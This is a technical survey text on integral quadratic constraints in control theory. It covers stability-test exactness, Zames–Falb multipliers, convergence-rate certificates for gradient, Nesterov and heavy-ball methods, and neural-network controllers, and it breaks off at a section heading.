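For the spring of uncertain stiffness, the gain test's limit of 0.199 is exact if the uncertain component can be any system with gain at most 1, but conservative if it is a stiffness that varies with time. Both cases use the same constraint and the same test, and differ only in which components are allowed.

Whether a test is exact depends on the class of components. If the class contains everything that satisfies the constraints, a general theorem shows that the test is exact under mild conditions. There is no such theorem for the components an engineer has in mind, such as saturations or varying stiffnesses, and most of the known results for these show that the test is not exact.

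### The lossless S-procedure

The S-procedure is a way to prove that one quadratic inequality follows from others. To show that σ₀(z) ≤ 0 for every z with σ₁(z) ≥ 0, …, σₙ(z) ≥ 0, it is enough to find weights x₁, …, xₙ ≥ 0 such that σ₀ + x₁σ₁ + … + xₙσₙ ≤ 0 for all z. The procedure is lossless if such weights exist whenever the implication is true.

For ordinary vectors it can lose information. Let z consist of two numbers a and b, with

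σ₁ = 2ab + a² − b², σ₂ = 2ab − a² + b², σ₀ = 0.7(a² + b²) − 2ab.

If σ₁ and σ₂ are nonnegative, then 2ab ≥ |a² − b²|. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + (2ab)², the sum a² + b² is at most √2 · 2ab, so σ₀ ≤ 0. But no weights x₁ and x₂ can prove this by making the weighted sum nonpositive everywhere. The weighted sum is 0.7 + x₁ − x₂ at (1, 0) and 0.7 − x₁ + x₂ at (0, 1). These two values add up to 1.4, so at least one of them is positive.

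Now let a and b be signals, and let each σ be an integral over time. The pair (a, b) that equals (1, 0) for one second and (0, 1) for the next has σ₁ = σ₂ = 0 and σ₀ = 1.4. The implication is therefore false for signals, so the procedure is lossless here.

The general proof uses the same idea. For any two signals z₁ and z₂, if z₂ is delayed long enough, the two hardly overlap. As the delay grows, the value of σₖ at √λ·z₁ + √(1−λ)·(delayed z₂) approaches λσₖ(z₁) + (1−λ)σₖ(z₂). The closure of the set of achievable lists (σ₀, …, σₙ) is therefore convex. If the implication is true, this closure contains no list whose entries are all positive, so a hyperplane separates it from the set of such lists. The hyperplane's coefficients are the weights.

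Khong and Su prove a version for countably many constraints. It requires that the multipliers be time-invariant and uniformly bounded, that the overlap terms vanish for all constraints together, and that some signal satisfy every constraint with a common margin. Without such a signal, the weight on σ₀ could be zero, in which case the separation would imply nothing about σ₀.

To apply this to a loop, let z consist of u and a disturbance d, with v = Gu + d. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be the integrals of the IQCs and let σ₀ = ‖u‖² − γ²‖d‖². Suppose all finite-energy signals that satisfy the IQCs obey ‖u‖ ≤ γ‖d‖. Then suitable weights exist, and setting d = 0 gives

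x₁σ₁(Gu, u) + … + xₙσₙ(Gu, u) ≤ −‖u‖²,

which is the frequency test, passed with a margin. So if the test fails, no gain bound γ holds for all signals that fit both G and the constraints. This is the basis for Megretski and Rantzer's statement that some bounded operator then satisfies all the IQCs and destabilizes the loop.

Van Scoy and Lessard (2019), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints*, construct the bad signals explicitly in discrete time. They compute the smallest decay rate that the LMI can certify. If this rate is exactly 1, a dual solution yields a trajectory that keeps oscillating or stays constant, provided that some starting vector makes the trajectory satisfy all the constraints at once. Deciding whether such a vector exists is NP-hard in general but easy in some cases. If the dual solution takes its simplest form, a single vector, the trajectory satisfies the constraints at every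 instant, not just in total.

### Why a specific class is harder

The sector constraint ∫u(v − u) dt ≥ 0 allows a component to violate the sector at some instants if it compensates at others, whereas a saturation stays within the sector at every instant. To prove that a failed test implies instability for saturations or similar functions, one has to find a destabilizing function, but the S-procedure provides only signals.

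Khong and Su note that enlarging the class of components makes a destabilizing one easier to find but gives a stability proof more to cover. For the Zames–Falb constraints, they identify a class of nonlinear components with memory for which the existence of a multiplier is necessary for robust stability. For a smaller class, it is sufficient. The memoryless, time-invariant members of this smaller class are the monotone functions, and Khong and Su leave open whether a multiplier is necessary for them. The linear time-invariant members are constant gains, for which a multiplier is not necessary.

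### The circle criterion, Popov's criterion and structured uncertainty

For a sector [−1, 1], the circle criterion is the gain test, so it is exact for all components with gain at most 1. Kharitenko also lists it as exact for memoryless time-varying nonlinearities in a sector. The spring is a counterexample, since it is stable for every varying stiffness when, for example, a = 0.25. Megretski and Rantzer call the criterion only sufficient for a gain that varies between −1 and 1.

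Megretski proposed using periodic signals to study how conservative the circle criterion can be for such gains. Let x be the plant's input over a period of n steps and y = Hx its output, where H is a cyclic matrix (each row is the previous one shifted by one place). If |yᵢ| ≥ |xᵢ| at every step, the gains xᵢ/yᵢ lie between −1 and 1 and sustain the oscillation. The circle criterion fails once the largest singular value of H reaches 1. Megretski asked whether there is a constant γ, the same for all n, such that an oscillation of this kind exists whenever the largest singular value is at least γ. If so, the criterion would be exact up to a constant factor for plants of any order.

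There is no such constant. *The answer in Problem 3 … is negative* (Megretski, 2001) gives matrices for odd n whose largest singular value is tan(90°(1 − 1/n)), which is 1.7 for n = 3 and 64 for n = 101, yet scaling the matrix down even slightly leaves no x with the required property. *Conservatism of the Circle Criterion* (Rump, 2001) shows that the threshold grows in proportion to n, because a singular value of 5.83n is always enough and n/4 is not always enough. Megretski remarks that the negative answer does not seem to imply anything important. It rules out one way to bound the conservatism, but a loop without an n-step oscillation may still oscillate with another period.

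Popov's criterion is also conservative. According to Kharitenko, Pyatnitskii proved this in 1973 by showing that some absolutely stable systems fail it. The saturating loop does not prove it, even though Popov's limit there is 8.90 and the true limit is infinite, because the criterion also covers functions in the sector with steeper slopes than saturation. Lipkovich and Fradkov (2015), in *About the necessity of Popov criterion for a special Lyapunov function existence*, study a weaker kind of necessity. For systems with several nonlinearities, they ask when there is a Lyapunov function consisting of a quadratic form plus integrals of the nonlinearities. A system without such a function may still be stable.

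For linear perturbations in separate places, the convex upper bound on the structured singular value μ is not exact, and Treil showed in 1999 that the gap can be arbitrarily large. But the bound does equal the structured singular value of several identical copies of the system when the perturbations may also connect one copy to another.

### The Zames–Falb test and the lifted loop

Because no one knew of a stronger test for monotone and slope-restricted functions, Carrasco conjectured that the Zames–Falb test is exact, meaning that if no multiplier exists, some function in the class destabilizes the loop.

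Kharitenko and Scherer (2022) proved in *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems* that the Zames–Falb test is exact for a larger, "lifted" loop. This loop has d copies of G side by side, so u and v become vectors with d entries. The gradient of a convex function F of d variables replaces φ and may connect the copies. The Zames–Falb constraint still holds because its proof uses only the convexity of F. The frequency test is the same as for a single copy, so a multiplier that certifies the single loop also certifies the lifted loop for every d. The test must therefore fail if any lifted loop is unstable, even if the original loop is stable.

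Kharitenko and Scherer's main theorem is the converse. If the best multiplier, suitably normalized, passes the test with a margin of ε, the gains of the lifted loops reach at least 1/√(8ε). If no multiplier passes, these gains are unbounded.

The proof constructs the destabilizing component. At N equally spaced frequencies, the search for a multiplier is a linear program, and if it has no solution, the dual program gives a nonnegative weight for each frequency. Choose an input u with period N whose power at each frequency equals that weight, and let v be the response of G. The dual constraints then say that no time shift raises the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ. (For a finite slope limit k, v − u/k again replaces v.)

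A monotone function can pass through the N points (vᵢ, uᵢ) only if no rearrangement raises the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ. For scalar signals, another rearrangement sometimes raises the sum even when no shift does. With enough copies, though, one can choose vectors uᵢ and vⱼ whose inner product depends only on i − j. Then, because no shift raises the sum, no product uᵢ·vⱼ exceeds uᵢ·vᵢ. No rearrangement can therefore raise the sum, and a convex function exists whose gradient passes through all the points.

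The theorem left open whether a single copy can be stable when the lifted loop is not. Kharitenko and Scherer expected that it can, by analogy with μ.

### The refutation of Carrasco's conjecture

Their example was the discrete-time plant

G(z) = (1.1z + 0.6)/(z² + 1.8z + 0.9), with u = φ(v),

where φ has slopes between 0 and k. A constant gain destabilizes this loop at about k = 2.18. Multipliers exist only up to about k = 1.8408. (The 2022 paper gave 1.86.) Beyond this limit, the five frequencies 0, ±72 and ±144 degrees per step are enough to rule out every multiplier, and at most five copies of G are enough for an unstable lifted loop.

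For the single loop, Seiler and Carrasco's construction proves instability from k = 2.1471 upward. To check this by hand, let φ be zero up to v = 0.267 and then rise with slope 2.1471. If u repeats the values 1, 0, 0, the plant's output repeats 0.733, 0.267, −0.541, and φ maps these back to 1, 0, 0. For k between 1.8408 and 2.1471, it was unknown whether the loop is stable until July 2026, when Kharitenko proved that it is stable in most of this range.

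The proof started from an example for just two samples, which OpenAI's language model ChatGPT 5.5 Pro supplied. Let x = (x₁, x₂) be two inputs of a monotone function with φ(0) = 0, and y = (y₁, y₂) the outputs. A Zames–Falb constraint contains only products of an input and an output. The new constraint also contains squares:

|x|² + |y|² + 2yᵀBx ≥ 0, with B = [3/4, 1; −2, 3/4].

To verify it, suppose first that x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, and write x = (a + b, a) and y = (c + e, c) with nonnegative a, b, c and e. Multiplying out gives

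yᵀBx = 0.5ac + 1.75ae − 1.25bc + 0.75be ≥ −1.25bc.

Since |x| ≥ b and |y| ≥ √2·c, the right side is at least −0.89|x||y|, and the constraint follows. The other orderings of x₁, x₂ and zero work similarly.

The new constraint contains information that the Zames–Falb constraints on two samples lack, because it cannot be obtained by adding one of them to an expression that is never negative for any x and y. Obtaining it that way would require a doubly hyperdominant matrix M for which B − M has norm at most 1. The upper right entry of M cannot be positive, so the upper right entry of B − M is at least 1. The norm bound then forces that entry to be exactly 1 and the entry below it to be zero, so the lower right entry of M is 3/4. The row sums of M must be nonnegative, so its lower left entry is at least −3/4. The lower left entry of B − M is then at most −1.25, which violates the norm bound, so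 no such M exists.

This alone does not refute the conjecture, which concerns loops that run forever. Kharitenko therefore built a stability test from all quadratic constraints on N consecutive samples. Checking whether a constraint is valid starts with sorting the N inputs together with zero, which gives (N + 1)! possible orders. The outputs follow the same order as the inputs because φ is monotone. Within each order, the nonnegative gaps between neighboring values determine the inputs and outputs. The constraint is valid if, for every order, its matrix in terms of the gaps is copositive, meaning that its quadratic form is nonnegative for all vectors with nonnegative entries. Valid constraints hold for every window of N samples, so they are hard IQCs, and a storage function completes the stability proof.

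Checking copositivity is intractable in general, so Kharitenko instead requires each matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with nonnegative entries. This condition is slightly stronger than copositivity and can be checked by solving an SDP.

| Samples N | Orders to check | k certified, Zames–Falb only | k certified, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.2845 | 0.3317 |
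| 3 | 24 | 0.8035 | 1.2304 |
| 4 | 120 | 1.7046 | 2.0784 |
| 5 | 720 | 1.7336 | 2.1466 |
| 6 | 5,040 | 1.8315 | 2.1466 |

With five samples, the new test comes within 0.0005 of the slope at which the loop is known to be unstable. For this loop, the Zames–Falb limit is about 14% too low. But the number of matrices grows factorially with the number of samples, which makes the new test impractical for long windows. Ten samples would require almost 40 million matrices.

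The entries in the table come from a solver that uses rounded numbers. To rule out rounding errors, Kharitenko also gives a certificate for N = 4 and k = 2. It consists of two 8 × 8 matrices, one for the constraint and one for the storage function. Their entries are whole multiples of 0.00001, so anyone can verify in rational arithmetic that they satisfy the conditions exactly. Because 2 is above 1.8408, this certificate alone refutes the conjecture.

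The result also shows that, at least in discrete time, constraints beyond the Zames–Falb ones can help prove stability. Khong and Su, working in continuous time, showed that the Zames–Falb constraints completely characterize monotone functions among memoryless ones, and concluded that further constraints would not help. But components with memory can also satisfy all the Zames–Falb constraints, and a proof that uses only these constraints has to cover those components too. Additional constraints can exclude some of them while still admitting every monotone function.

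### Finding a destabilizing function in the dual solution

For an individual loop, a failed test can still lead to a proof of instability. Gyotoku and colleagues consider a loop with several copies of one function, uᵢ = φ(vᵢ), and look for such a proof in the dual of the LMI with a constant Zames–Falb matrix. As in the proof of the KYP lemma, one can read the dual matrix as an average of products of the entries of the state x and the input u. If the matrix has rank one, a single pair (x, u) accounts for the whole average.

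The dual equations then have direct meanings. One of them reduces to

xxᵀ = (Ax + Bu)(Ax + Bu)ᵀ,

so the next state Ax + Bu is either x or −x. The sign condition, that each entry of Ax + Bu has the same sign as the corresponding entry of x, excludes −x. (If φ is odd, −x would prove instability too, because the state would alternate between x and −x forever.) The remaining equations imply, for every pair of entries,

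(uᵢ − uⱼ)[(vᵢ − vⱼ) − (uᵢ − uⱼ)] ≥ 0,

which means that the line between the points (vᵢ, uᵢ) and (vⱼ, uⱼ) has a slope between 0 and 1. The same holds for lines to the origin. Connecting these points and the origin as in Seiler and Carrasco's construction gives a function in the class that holds the loop at x.

In a numerical example with two states and four copies of φ, the state is x = (1.3898, 1.0337), and φ passes through the origin and these points:

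| v | φ(v) |
|---|---|
| −1.2417 | −0.0582 |
| −0.9277 | −0.0513 |
| −0.4440 | −0.0513 |
| 0.9210 | 0.0151 |

The theorem assumes that the direct path from u to v has gain below 1, and the matrix in this example violates that assumption. Substituting the numbers into the plant's equations still confirms that x is an equilibrium. A simulation from (−0.5, −0.5) converges to zero, so a few trial runs could easily have missed this equilibrium.

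The method covers slopes between 0 and 1 and finds only functions that hold the loop at a fixed state. If the dual solution has a higher rank, the failed test is inconclusive.

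## Optimization algorithms: certified rates compared with known answers

To minimize a function f of many variables, such as the error of a statistical model, a computer usually starts from a guess and improves it step by step. The simplest rule is the gradient method,

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − α∇f(xₙ).

Gradient descent uses the update xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − α∇f(xₙ), where α is the step size and the gradient ∇f points in the direction in which f rises fastest. This update is a feedback loop. The nominal system adds −αuₙ to the current point xₙ, and the uncertain component receives xₙ and returns uₙ = ∇f(xₙ). The gradient is treated as uncertain because the method has to work for a whole class of functions. Proving that the method converges for every f in the class therefore means proving robust stability.

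*Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Lessard, Recht and Packard, 2014) applied IQCs to optimization algorithms, treated as feedback loops. This allows a rare check on the theory, because mathematicians know the exact worst-case convergence rate for some algorithms and we can compare the certified rate with it.

### The gradient as an uncertain component

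Let f be strongly convex with parameter m > 0, meaning that f(x) − m|x|²/2 is convex, and let its gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. For a function of one variable, the slope of ∇f then lies between m and L. The ratio κ = L/m is the condition number. When κ is large, the graph of f can be a long, narrow valley, where the gradient method progresses slowly.

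Place the minimizer at zero and write v for the point at which the algorithm evaluates the gradient. Then u = ∇f(v) satisfies the sector constraint

(u − mv)ᵀ(Lv − u) ≥ 0.

It also satisfies Zames–Falb constraints, whose proof uses only convexity.

Faster methods add momentum, which carries part of the last step over into the next one. Lessard and colleagues write three well-known methods as one family:

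vₙ = xₙ + η(xₙ − xₙ₋₁), xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + β(xₙ − xₙ₋₁) − α∇f(vₙ).

This iteration is the gradient method when β = η = 0, Polyak's heavy-ball method when η = 0, and Nesterov's accelerated method when η = β. The state consists of xₙ and xₙ₋₁. If f has a million variables, the nominal system consists of a million identical copies of a two-state system, and Lessard and colleagues prove that solving the LMI for one copy gives the same result as solving it for the full system. A typical P is a 3 × 3 matrix, and a laptop solves the SDP in under 10 milliseconds.

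### Weighted constraints certify a rate

An algorithm that converges after a billion steps is of little use, so a certificate should also give a rate, which is a number ρ < 1 with |xₙ| ≤ Kρⁿ|x₀| for some constant K. Lessard and colleagues therefore define a ρ-hard IQC. With y the output of the constraint's filter, it requires

Σ ρ⁻²ⁿ yₙᵀMyₙ ≥ 0, summed from n = 0 to N, for every N.

Setting ρ = 1 gives an ordinary hard IQC. For smaller ρ the weights grow with time, so an early surplus offsets less of a later deficit. A constraint that holds at each step separately, like the sector constraint, is ρ-hard for every ρ.

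The matching LMI requires a positive definite P and a number λ ≥ 0 such that V = xᵀPx satisfies

V(xₙ₊₁) − ρ²V(xₙ) + λyₙᵀMyₙ ≤ 0.

When this is multiplied by ρ⁻²ⁿ and summed over the steps, all but the first and last values of V cancel. The weighted sum of the constraint is nonnegative, so V(x_N) ≤ ρ²ᴺV(x₀). The constant K is the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P. Because ρ² multiplies P, one solves the LMI with ρ fixed and finds the smallest feasible ρ by bisection.

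The Zames–Falb constraint with a shift of one step is hard but not ρ-hard. It becomes ρ-hard if the shifted term has the weight ρ²:

Σ ρ⁻²ⁿ (uₙ − mvₙ)ᵀ[(Lvₙ − uₙ) − ρ²(Lvₙ₋₁ − uₙ₋₁)] ≥ 0.

To prove this, let g be f − m|x|²/2, shifted by a constant so that its minimum is zero. Convexity makes qₙ = (L − m)g(vₙ) − |∇g(vₙ)|²/2 nonnegative at each step. The nth product is at least qₙ − ρ²qₙ₋₁, so the weighted sum is at least ρ⁻²ᴺq_N.

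*Robust and structure exploiting optimization algorithms* (Michalowsky, Scherer and Ebenbauer, 2019) reaches the same goal by rescaling. It multiplies every signal by ρ⁻ⁿ, which turns G(z) into G(ρz), and applies the standard stability theorem to the rescaled loop. If the rescaled signals have finite energy, the original ones decay at least as fast as ρⁿ. In the rescaled loop, a shift by i steps into the past or future can have a weight of at most ρ to the power |i|, so certifying a faster rate requires relying less on comparisons between different steps.

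### The gradient method: an exact match

For the gradient method with the sector constraint, P is a single number, which we can set to 1. The LMI requires

[1 − ρ², −α; −α, α²] + λ[−2mL, L + m; L + m, −2]

to be negative semidefinite. Take α = 2/(L + m) and λ = α²/2. Every entry except the upper left one becomes zero, and that entry is not positive if

ρ² ≥ 1 − 4mL/(L + m)² = ((L − m)/(L + m))².

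The certified rate is therefore (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). This is also the true worst-case rate, since for f = mx²/2 each step multiplies x by 1 − αm = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

The small-gain argument explains the result by splitting the gradient into u = (L + m)v/2 + r, where the sector constraint bounds |r| by (L − m)|v|/2. With this step size, the first term alone would move x exactly to zero, so xₙ₊₁ = −αrₙ, which is at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) times as long as xₙ.

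For a general step size α, Lessard and colleagues obtain a rate equal to the larger of |1 − αm| and |1 − αL|, and quadratic functions again attain this rate. Polyak had proved the same formula for twice differentiable f. The IQC proof uses only the sector constraint, so it doesn't need the second derivative and remains valid if f changes from one step to the next.

A second comparison uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which minimizes a sum f + g, where g is convex but need not be differentiable. Each step solves two smaller minimization problems. Lessard (2022), in *The Analysis of Optimization Algorithms*, bounds the convergence rate with one sector constraint for each function. The computed bounds match the rates on particular quadratic functions for all the step sizes plotted. At the best step size, 1/√(Lm), an explicit solution of the LMI gives a rate bound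 of √L/(√L + √m). An earlier published bound is the square root of this number, so it guarantees the same accuracy only after twice as many steps.

### Nesterov's method: a gap of at most 1.4

With the standard tuning α = 1/L and β = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), Nesterov's method has an exact rate of 1 − 1/√κ on quadratic functions. For κ = 100 this is 0.90, compared with 0.98 for the gradient method.

With the sector constraint alone, Lessard and colleagues could certify convergence of Nesterov's method only for κ below about 11.7. The sector constraint allows f to change at every step, and Nesterov's method, unlike the gradient method, is not robust to such changes. Adding the weighted one-step constraint, which holds only if f stays the same, gives a better rate than the √(1 − 1/√κ) that Nesterov had proved. Nesterov's bound implies about twice as many steps as quadratic functions need, and the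 IQC bound about 1.4 times as many. Since quadratic functions belong to the class, the IQC bound overstates the worst-case number of steps by a factor of at most 1.4.

Lessard obtains the same numbers from a Lyapunov function that adds f to a quadratic function of the state. In a simulation with κ = 100, the distance to the minimizer and the value of f both rose at times, but the Lyapunov function decreased at every step.

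### Heavy-ball: the failed certificate is right

Polyak's tuning of the heavy-ball method is

α = 4/(√L + √m)², β = ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))².

On quadratic functions, heavy-ball's rate is (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), and no gradient-based method has a better worst-case rate for them. Polyak also proved that heavy-ball reaches this rate on other strongly convex functions if it starts close enough to the minimizer and f is twice differentiable there. But with the sector constraint, Lessard and colleagues could certify convergence from every starting point only for κ up to about 6. Adding the one-step constraint raised this limit to about 18.

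They therefore looked for a function with κ above 18 on which heavy-ball fails, and found one with m = 1 and L = 25. It has a single variable, and its gradient is

- 25x for x < 1,
- x + 24 for 1 ≤ x < 2,
- 25x − 24 for x ≥ 2.

Polyak's tuning gives α = 1/9 and β = 4/9, so the rule becomes xₙ₊₁ = (13xₙ − 4xₙ₋₁ − ∇f(xₙ))/9. It has a cycle of three points, 792/1225, −2208/1225 and 2592/1225:

| Current point | Gradient | Next point |
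|---|---|---|
| 0.647 | 16.16 | −1.802 |
| −1.802 | −45.06 | 2.116 |
| 2.116 | 28.90 | 0.647 |

If heavy-ball starts at rest from any point between 3.07 and 3.46, it approaches this cycle and never reaches the minimum at zero. Lessard and colleagues prove that the cycle is attracting. Small deviations from it shrink by about a third per step once transients have died out.

This loop is also a second-order counterexample to Kalman's conjecture in discrete time, since it is stable for every constant slope from 1 to 25. Its oscillation is hidden, because trajectories that start near zero converge to zero.

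The certificate's limit for heavy-ball is in fact exact. Van Scoy and Lessard (2025), in *The Fastest Known First-Order Method for Minimizing Twice Continuously Differentiable Smooth Strongly Convex Functions*, solve the frequency test by hand with the one-step Zames–Falb constraint. Heavy-ball passes for every κ below 9 + 4√5, or about 17.94. At that value and above, three-point cycles exist. To see this, let heavy-ball visit p, q and r in turn, with q < p < r, and write s = √β and t = (r − p)/(p − q). The update rule determines the gradient at each point. A function in the class can have these gradients if the slopes between neighboring points lie between m and L, which requires

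(2 + s²) + (1 − s²)t ≤ (1 + s)² and (1 + 2s²) − (1 − s²)/t ≥ (1 − s)².

Some positive t satisfies both inequalities when s > ½ and (1 − s²)² ≤ s(2s − 1)(s + 2). The second condition first holds at s = (√5 − 1)/2, which corresponds to κ = 9 + 4√5.

Lessard and colleagues also tried another tuning, fixing α = 1/L and choosing the best β for each κ, but for large κ the certified rate was comparable to that of the gradient method. Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2023) proved in *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method* that, for every tuning, heavy-ball either cycles on some function in the class or is not substantially faster than the gradient method even on quadratic functions. Their cycling functions have two variables, and the one-variable case remained open until Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues (2026) proved the same conclusion for it in *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball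 Method in 1D*.

### From a dual solution to an actual function

In their 2019 work, Van Scoy and Lessard turn a dual solution into a trajectory by factoring the dual matrix into two matrices X and U, chosen so that

AX + BU = XF,

where A and B are the matrices of the nominal system and F is orthogonal, which means that it preserves lengths. For any vector v, the signals xₙ = XFⁿv and uₙ = UFⁿv then obey the nominal equations and never die out unless they are zero from the start. The angles of F's eigenvalues are the frequencies of the oscillation. A three-point cycle, for example, corresponds to angles of 0 and ±120 degrees.

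Even if some v makes the signals satisfy every IQC, they may not come from a function. For a function f to exist whose gradients at the points v₁, …, v_N are u₁, …, u_N, there must be function values f₁, …, f_N that fit the gradients. If m is zero, the condition is

fᵢ ≥ fⱼ + uⱼᵀ(vᵢ − vⱼ) + |uᵢ − uⱼ|²/(2L) for every pair i, j.

For positive m, this applies to f − m|x|²/2, with L − m in place of L. Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur (2015) proved in *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods* that such conditions are sufficient as well as necessary.

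Kharitenko and Scherer showed that the Zames–Falb test is exact for lifted loops. An algorithm applied to d variables is a lifted loop with d copies, so their result helps explain why IQCs do so well on algorithms. However, the result concerns stability and does not imply that the certified rates are exact.

### Exact worst cases for a finite number of steps

Performance estimation, introduced by Drori and Teboulle, computes the worst case directly. For an algorithm that runs for N steps, the unknowns are the points it visits and the gradient and function value at each. The computation maximizes the final error, subject to the algorithm's update rule and the conditions for a function in the assumed class to have those gradients and values. The points and gradients enter only through their inner products, so the problem is an SDP. If f is allowed enough variables, Taylor and colleagues' version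 gives the exact worst case for N steps and a function that attains it.

Taylor and colleagues report that the SDP grows as the square of the number of steps, and Lessard and colleagues call the original approach laborious beyond a few hundred steps. An IQC certificate has the same size for any number of steps, but its guarantee is weaker. Even where ρ is exact, the constant K can make the bound loose for short runs. For Nesterov's method, Lessard and colleagues found that the eigenvalue ratio of P grows in proportion to κ, so K grows like √κ.

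Later papers combine features of the two approaches. *Finite Step Performance of First-order Methods Using Interpolation Conditions Without Function Evaluations* (2020) eliminates the function values, as IQCs do. The number of conditions then grows factorially with the number of points, but an equivalent problem grows only quadratically. The same conditions also give bounds for infinitely many steps. *The AutoLyap software suite for computer-assisted Lyapunov analyses of first-order methods* (2025) describes algorithms as feedback loops, as IQC analysis does, and uses the exact conditions of performance estimation to search for a Lyapunov function. It also handles some nonconvex problems and algorithms whose step sizes change over time.

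### Designing algorithms

If a computer can rate an algorithm in milliseconds by solving an LMI, it can also search for a better one. Lessard and colleagues first added an error to the computed gradient, at most a fraction δ as long as the true gradient. This error satisfies its own sector constraint, which they stacked with the constraint on f.

The gradient method with step size 2/(L + m) is sensitive to gradient error. With 1% error, the analysis could not certify it for κ above 100. This limit is exact, because if f = Lx²/2 and the computed gradient is always 1% too long, each step multiplies x by 1 − 2.02L/(L + m), which is below −1 once κ exceeds 100. With the smaller step size 1/L, the method was certified at every error level tested, up to 50%. *Worst-case convergence analysis of relatively inexact gradient descent on smooth convex functions* (2025) reports a similar effect using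 performance estimation. A step size of 1.65/L speeds up convergence with exact gradients but slows it considerably when the gradients have 20% error.

Lessard and colleagues then evaluated a large grid of values for α, β and η, and kept the best combination for each κ and δ. With 1% error, the number of steps the best algorithms need grows roughly like √κ, as it does for Nesterov's method. With 50% error it grows like κ^0.75, still more slowly than the gradient method's κ. Michalowsky and colleagues replaced the grid with controller design, which searches for the algorithm's matrices directly. Their approach can also limit how strongly random errors in the gradient disturb the result, or use special structure in f. Every such algorithm needs a matrix A with an eigenvalue of 1, because the algorithm has to stay at the minimizer, wherever that is, once the gradient is zero.

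For strongly convex functions with parameters m and L, the best possible rate is 1 − 1/√κ. The Triple Momentum method, which Van Scoy, Freeman and Lynch published in 2017, attains it with

α = (1 + ρ)/L, β = ρ²/(2 − ρ), η = ρ²/((1 + ρ)(2 − ρ)), where ρ = 1 − 1/√κ.

According to Van Scoy and Lessard's 2025 paper, researchers who designed algorithms with Zames–Falb constraints arrived at the same rate. It also cites a separate proof by Drori and Taylor that no gradient-based method can improve on this rate, so the IQC bound is exact here too.

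Van Scoy and Lessard's method, C²-Momentum, is faster for functions whose second derivative is continuous. Such a function is almost quadratic near its minimizer, so any convergent algorithm eventually converges at the rate of the linearized loop. The IQC is therefore needed only to prove convergence, so the one-step constraint can have its full weight of 1 instead of ρ². The method uses the remaining freedom in α, β and η to improve the local rate. For κ below 9 + 4√5, it reduces to heavy-ball, and for larger κ its rate is slightly below 1 − √(2/κ).

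The last column of this table gives the number of steps that reduce the error 1,000-fold at κ = 1,000, if we set the constant K to 1.

| Functions | Method | Rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient in a sector | gradient method | (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) | 3,454 |
| strongly convex | Triple Momentum | 1 − 1/√κ | 215 |
| strongly convex, continuous second derivative | C²-Momentum | just below 1 − √(2/κ) | about 150 |
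| quadratic | heavy-ball | (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) | 109 |

All these rates are known to be the best possible for their class except that of C²-Momentum, because the best possible rate for functions with a continuous second derivative is unknown. In a simulation with κ = 1,000, C²-Momentum converged faster than Triple Momentum, while heavy-ball did not converge. The guarantee for C²-Momentum is weaker in that it describes how fast each run eventually converges but does not limit how many steps pass before the function looks quadratic.

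*Automated algorithm design for convex optimization problems with linear equality constraints* (2025) also extends the approach to constrained problems. It gives a gradient-based method for strongly convex functions whose variables must satisfy linear equations. The method updates all its variables in a single loop, so no step requires solving an inner problem first.

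## Simulated loops with neural network controllers: stability and reachable sets

A neural network controller contains no unknown parts, unlike the gradient in an optimization algorithm. But even a small network may apply a nonlinear function 64 times at each control step, which makes its formula too complicated for a direct proof. IQC analysis makes the proof manageable by replacing these functions with constraints, though the proof must then also cover every other function that satisfies the constraints.

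Engineers put up with this difficulty because nonlinear controllers can outperform linear ones. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, give an example with the unstable plant

xₙ₊₁ = 1.5xₙ + aₙ,

where the command a must stay between −1 and 1 and the starting state x₀ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. A linear controller a = −kx can have a gain k of at most 1, since a larger gain would break the limit at x₀ = 1. After one step, half of the error remains. The controller a = −sat(1.5x) removes the whole error if |x₀| is at most 2/3, and at least half of it otherwise. The mean squared error after one step is 1/36, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that no linear controller can get below 1/12, even if it has a memory. Saturation can be built from two ReLU neurons, so this controller is a very small neural network.

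### The network as a linear map and its activation functions

A layered network alternates between linear operations and an activation function φ, which acts on each number separately. A network with two hidden layers computes

v¹ = W₁x + b₁, u¹ = φ(v¹)

v² = W₂u¹ + b₂, u² = φ(v²)

a = W₃u² + b₃.

Training sets the weights W and the biases b. Now collect the inputs of all neurons in one vector v and their outputs in another vector u, and measure every signal from its equilibrium value, so that the biases cancel. Together with a plant xₙ₊₁ = Axₙ + Baₙ, this gives

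xₙ₊₁ = Axₙ + B[0, W₃]uₙ

vₙ = [W₁; 0]xₙ + [0, 0; W₂, 0]uₙ

uₙ = φ(vₙ).

This is a Lur'e system with one nonlinearity per neuron. The inputs v depend on the outputs u at the same instant, but each layer's inputs depend only on the outputs of earlier layers, so one can compute the values layer by layer and the loop is well-posed.

In 2007, Anderson, Young and colleagues used IQCs to analyze a loop with a recurrent network, whose neurons also receive past outputs. They computed a range of weights within which the loop is stable, and let reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error, adjust the weights inside that range. Interest revived when deep networks became common as controllers. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020), Yin, Seiler and Arcak analyze networks that are already trained.

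If neuron i lies in the sector [αᵢ, βᵢ], the whole network satisfies

Σ λᵢ(uᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − uᵢ) ≥ 0

for any weights λᵢ ≥ 0. The stability test looks for a positive definite P and weights λᵢ such that V = xᵀPx satisfies

V(xₙ₊₁) − V(xₙ) + Σ λᵢ(uᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − uᵢ) < 0

for all nonzero (x, u). Both xₙ₊₁ and v are linear in x and u, so this is an LMI. For a plant with two states and a network with 64 neurons, the matrix has 66 rows and there are 67 unknowns.

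### Certifying a region of safe starting states

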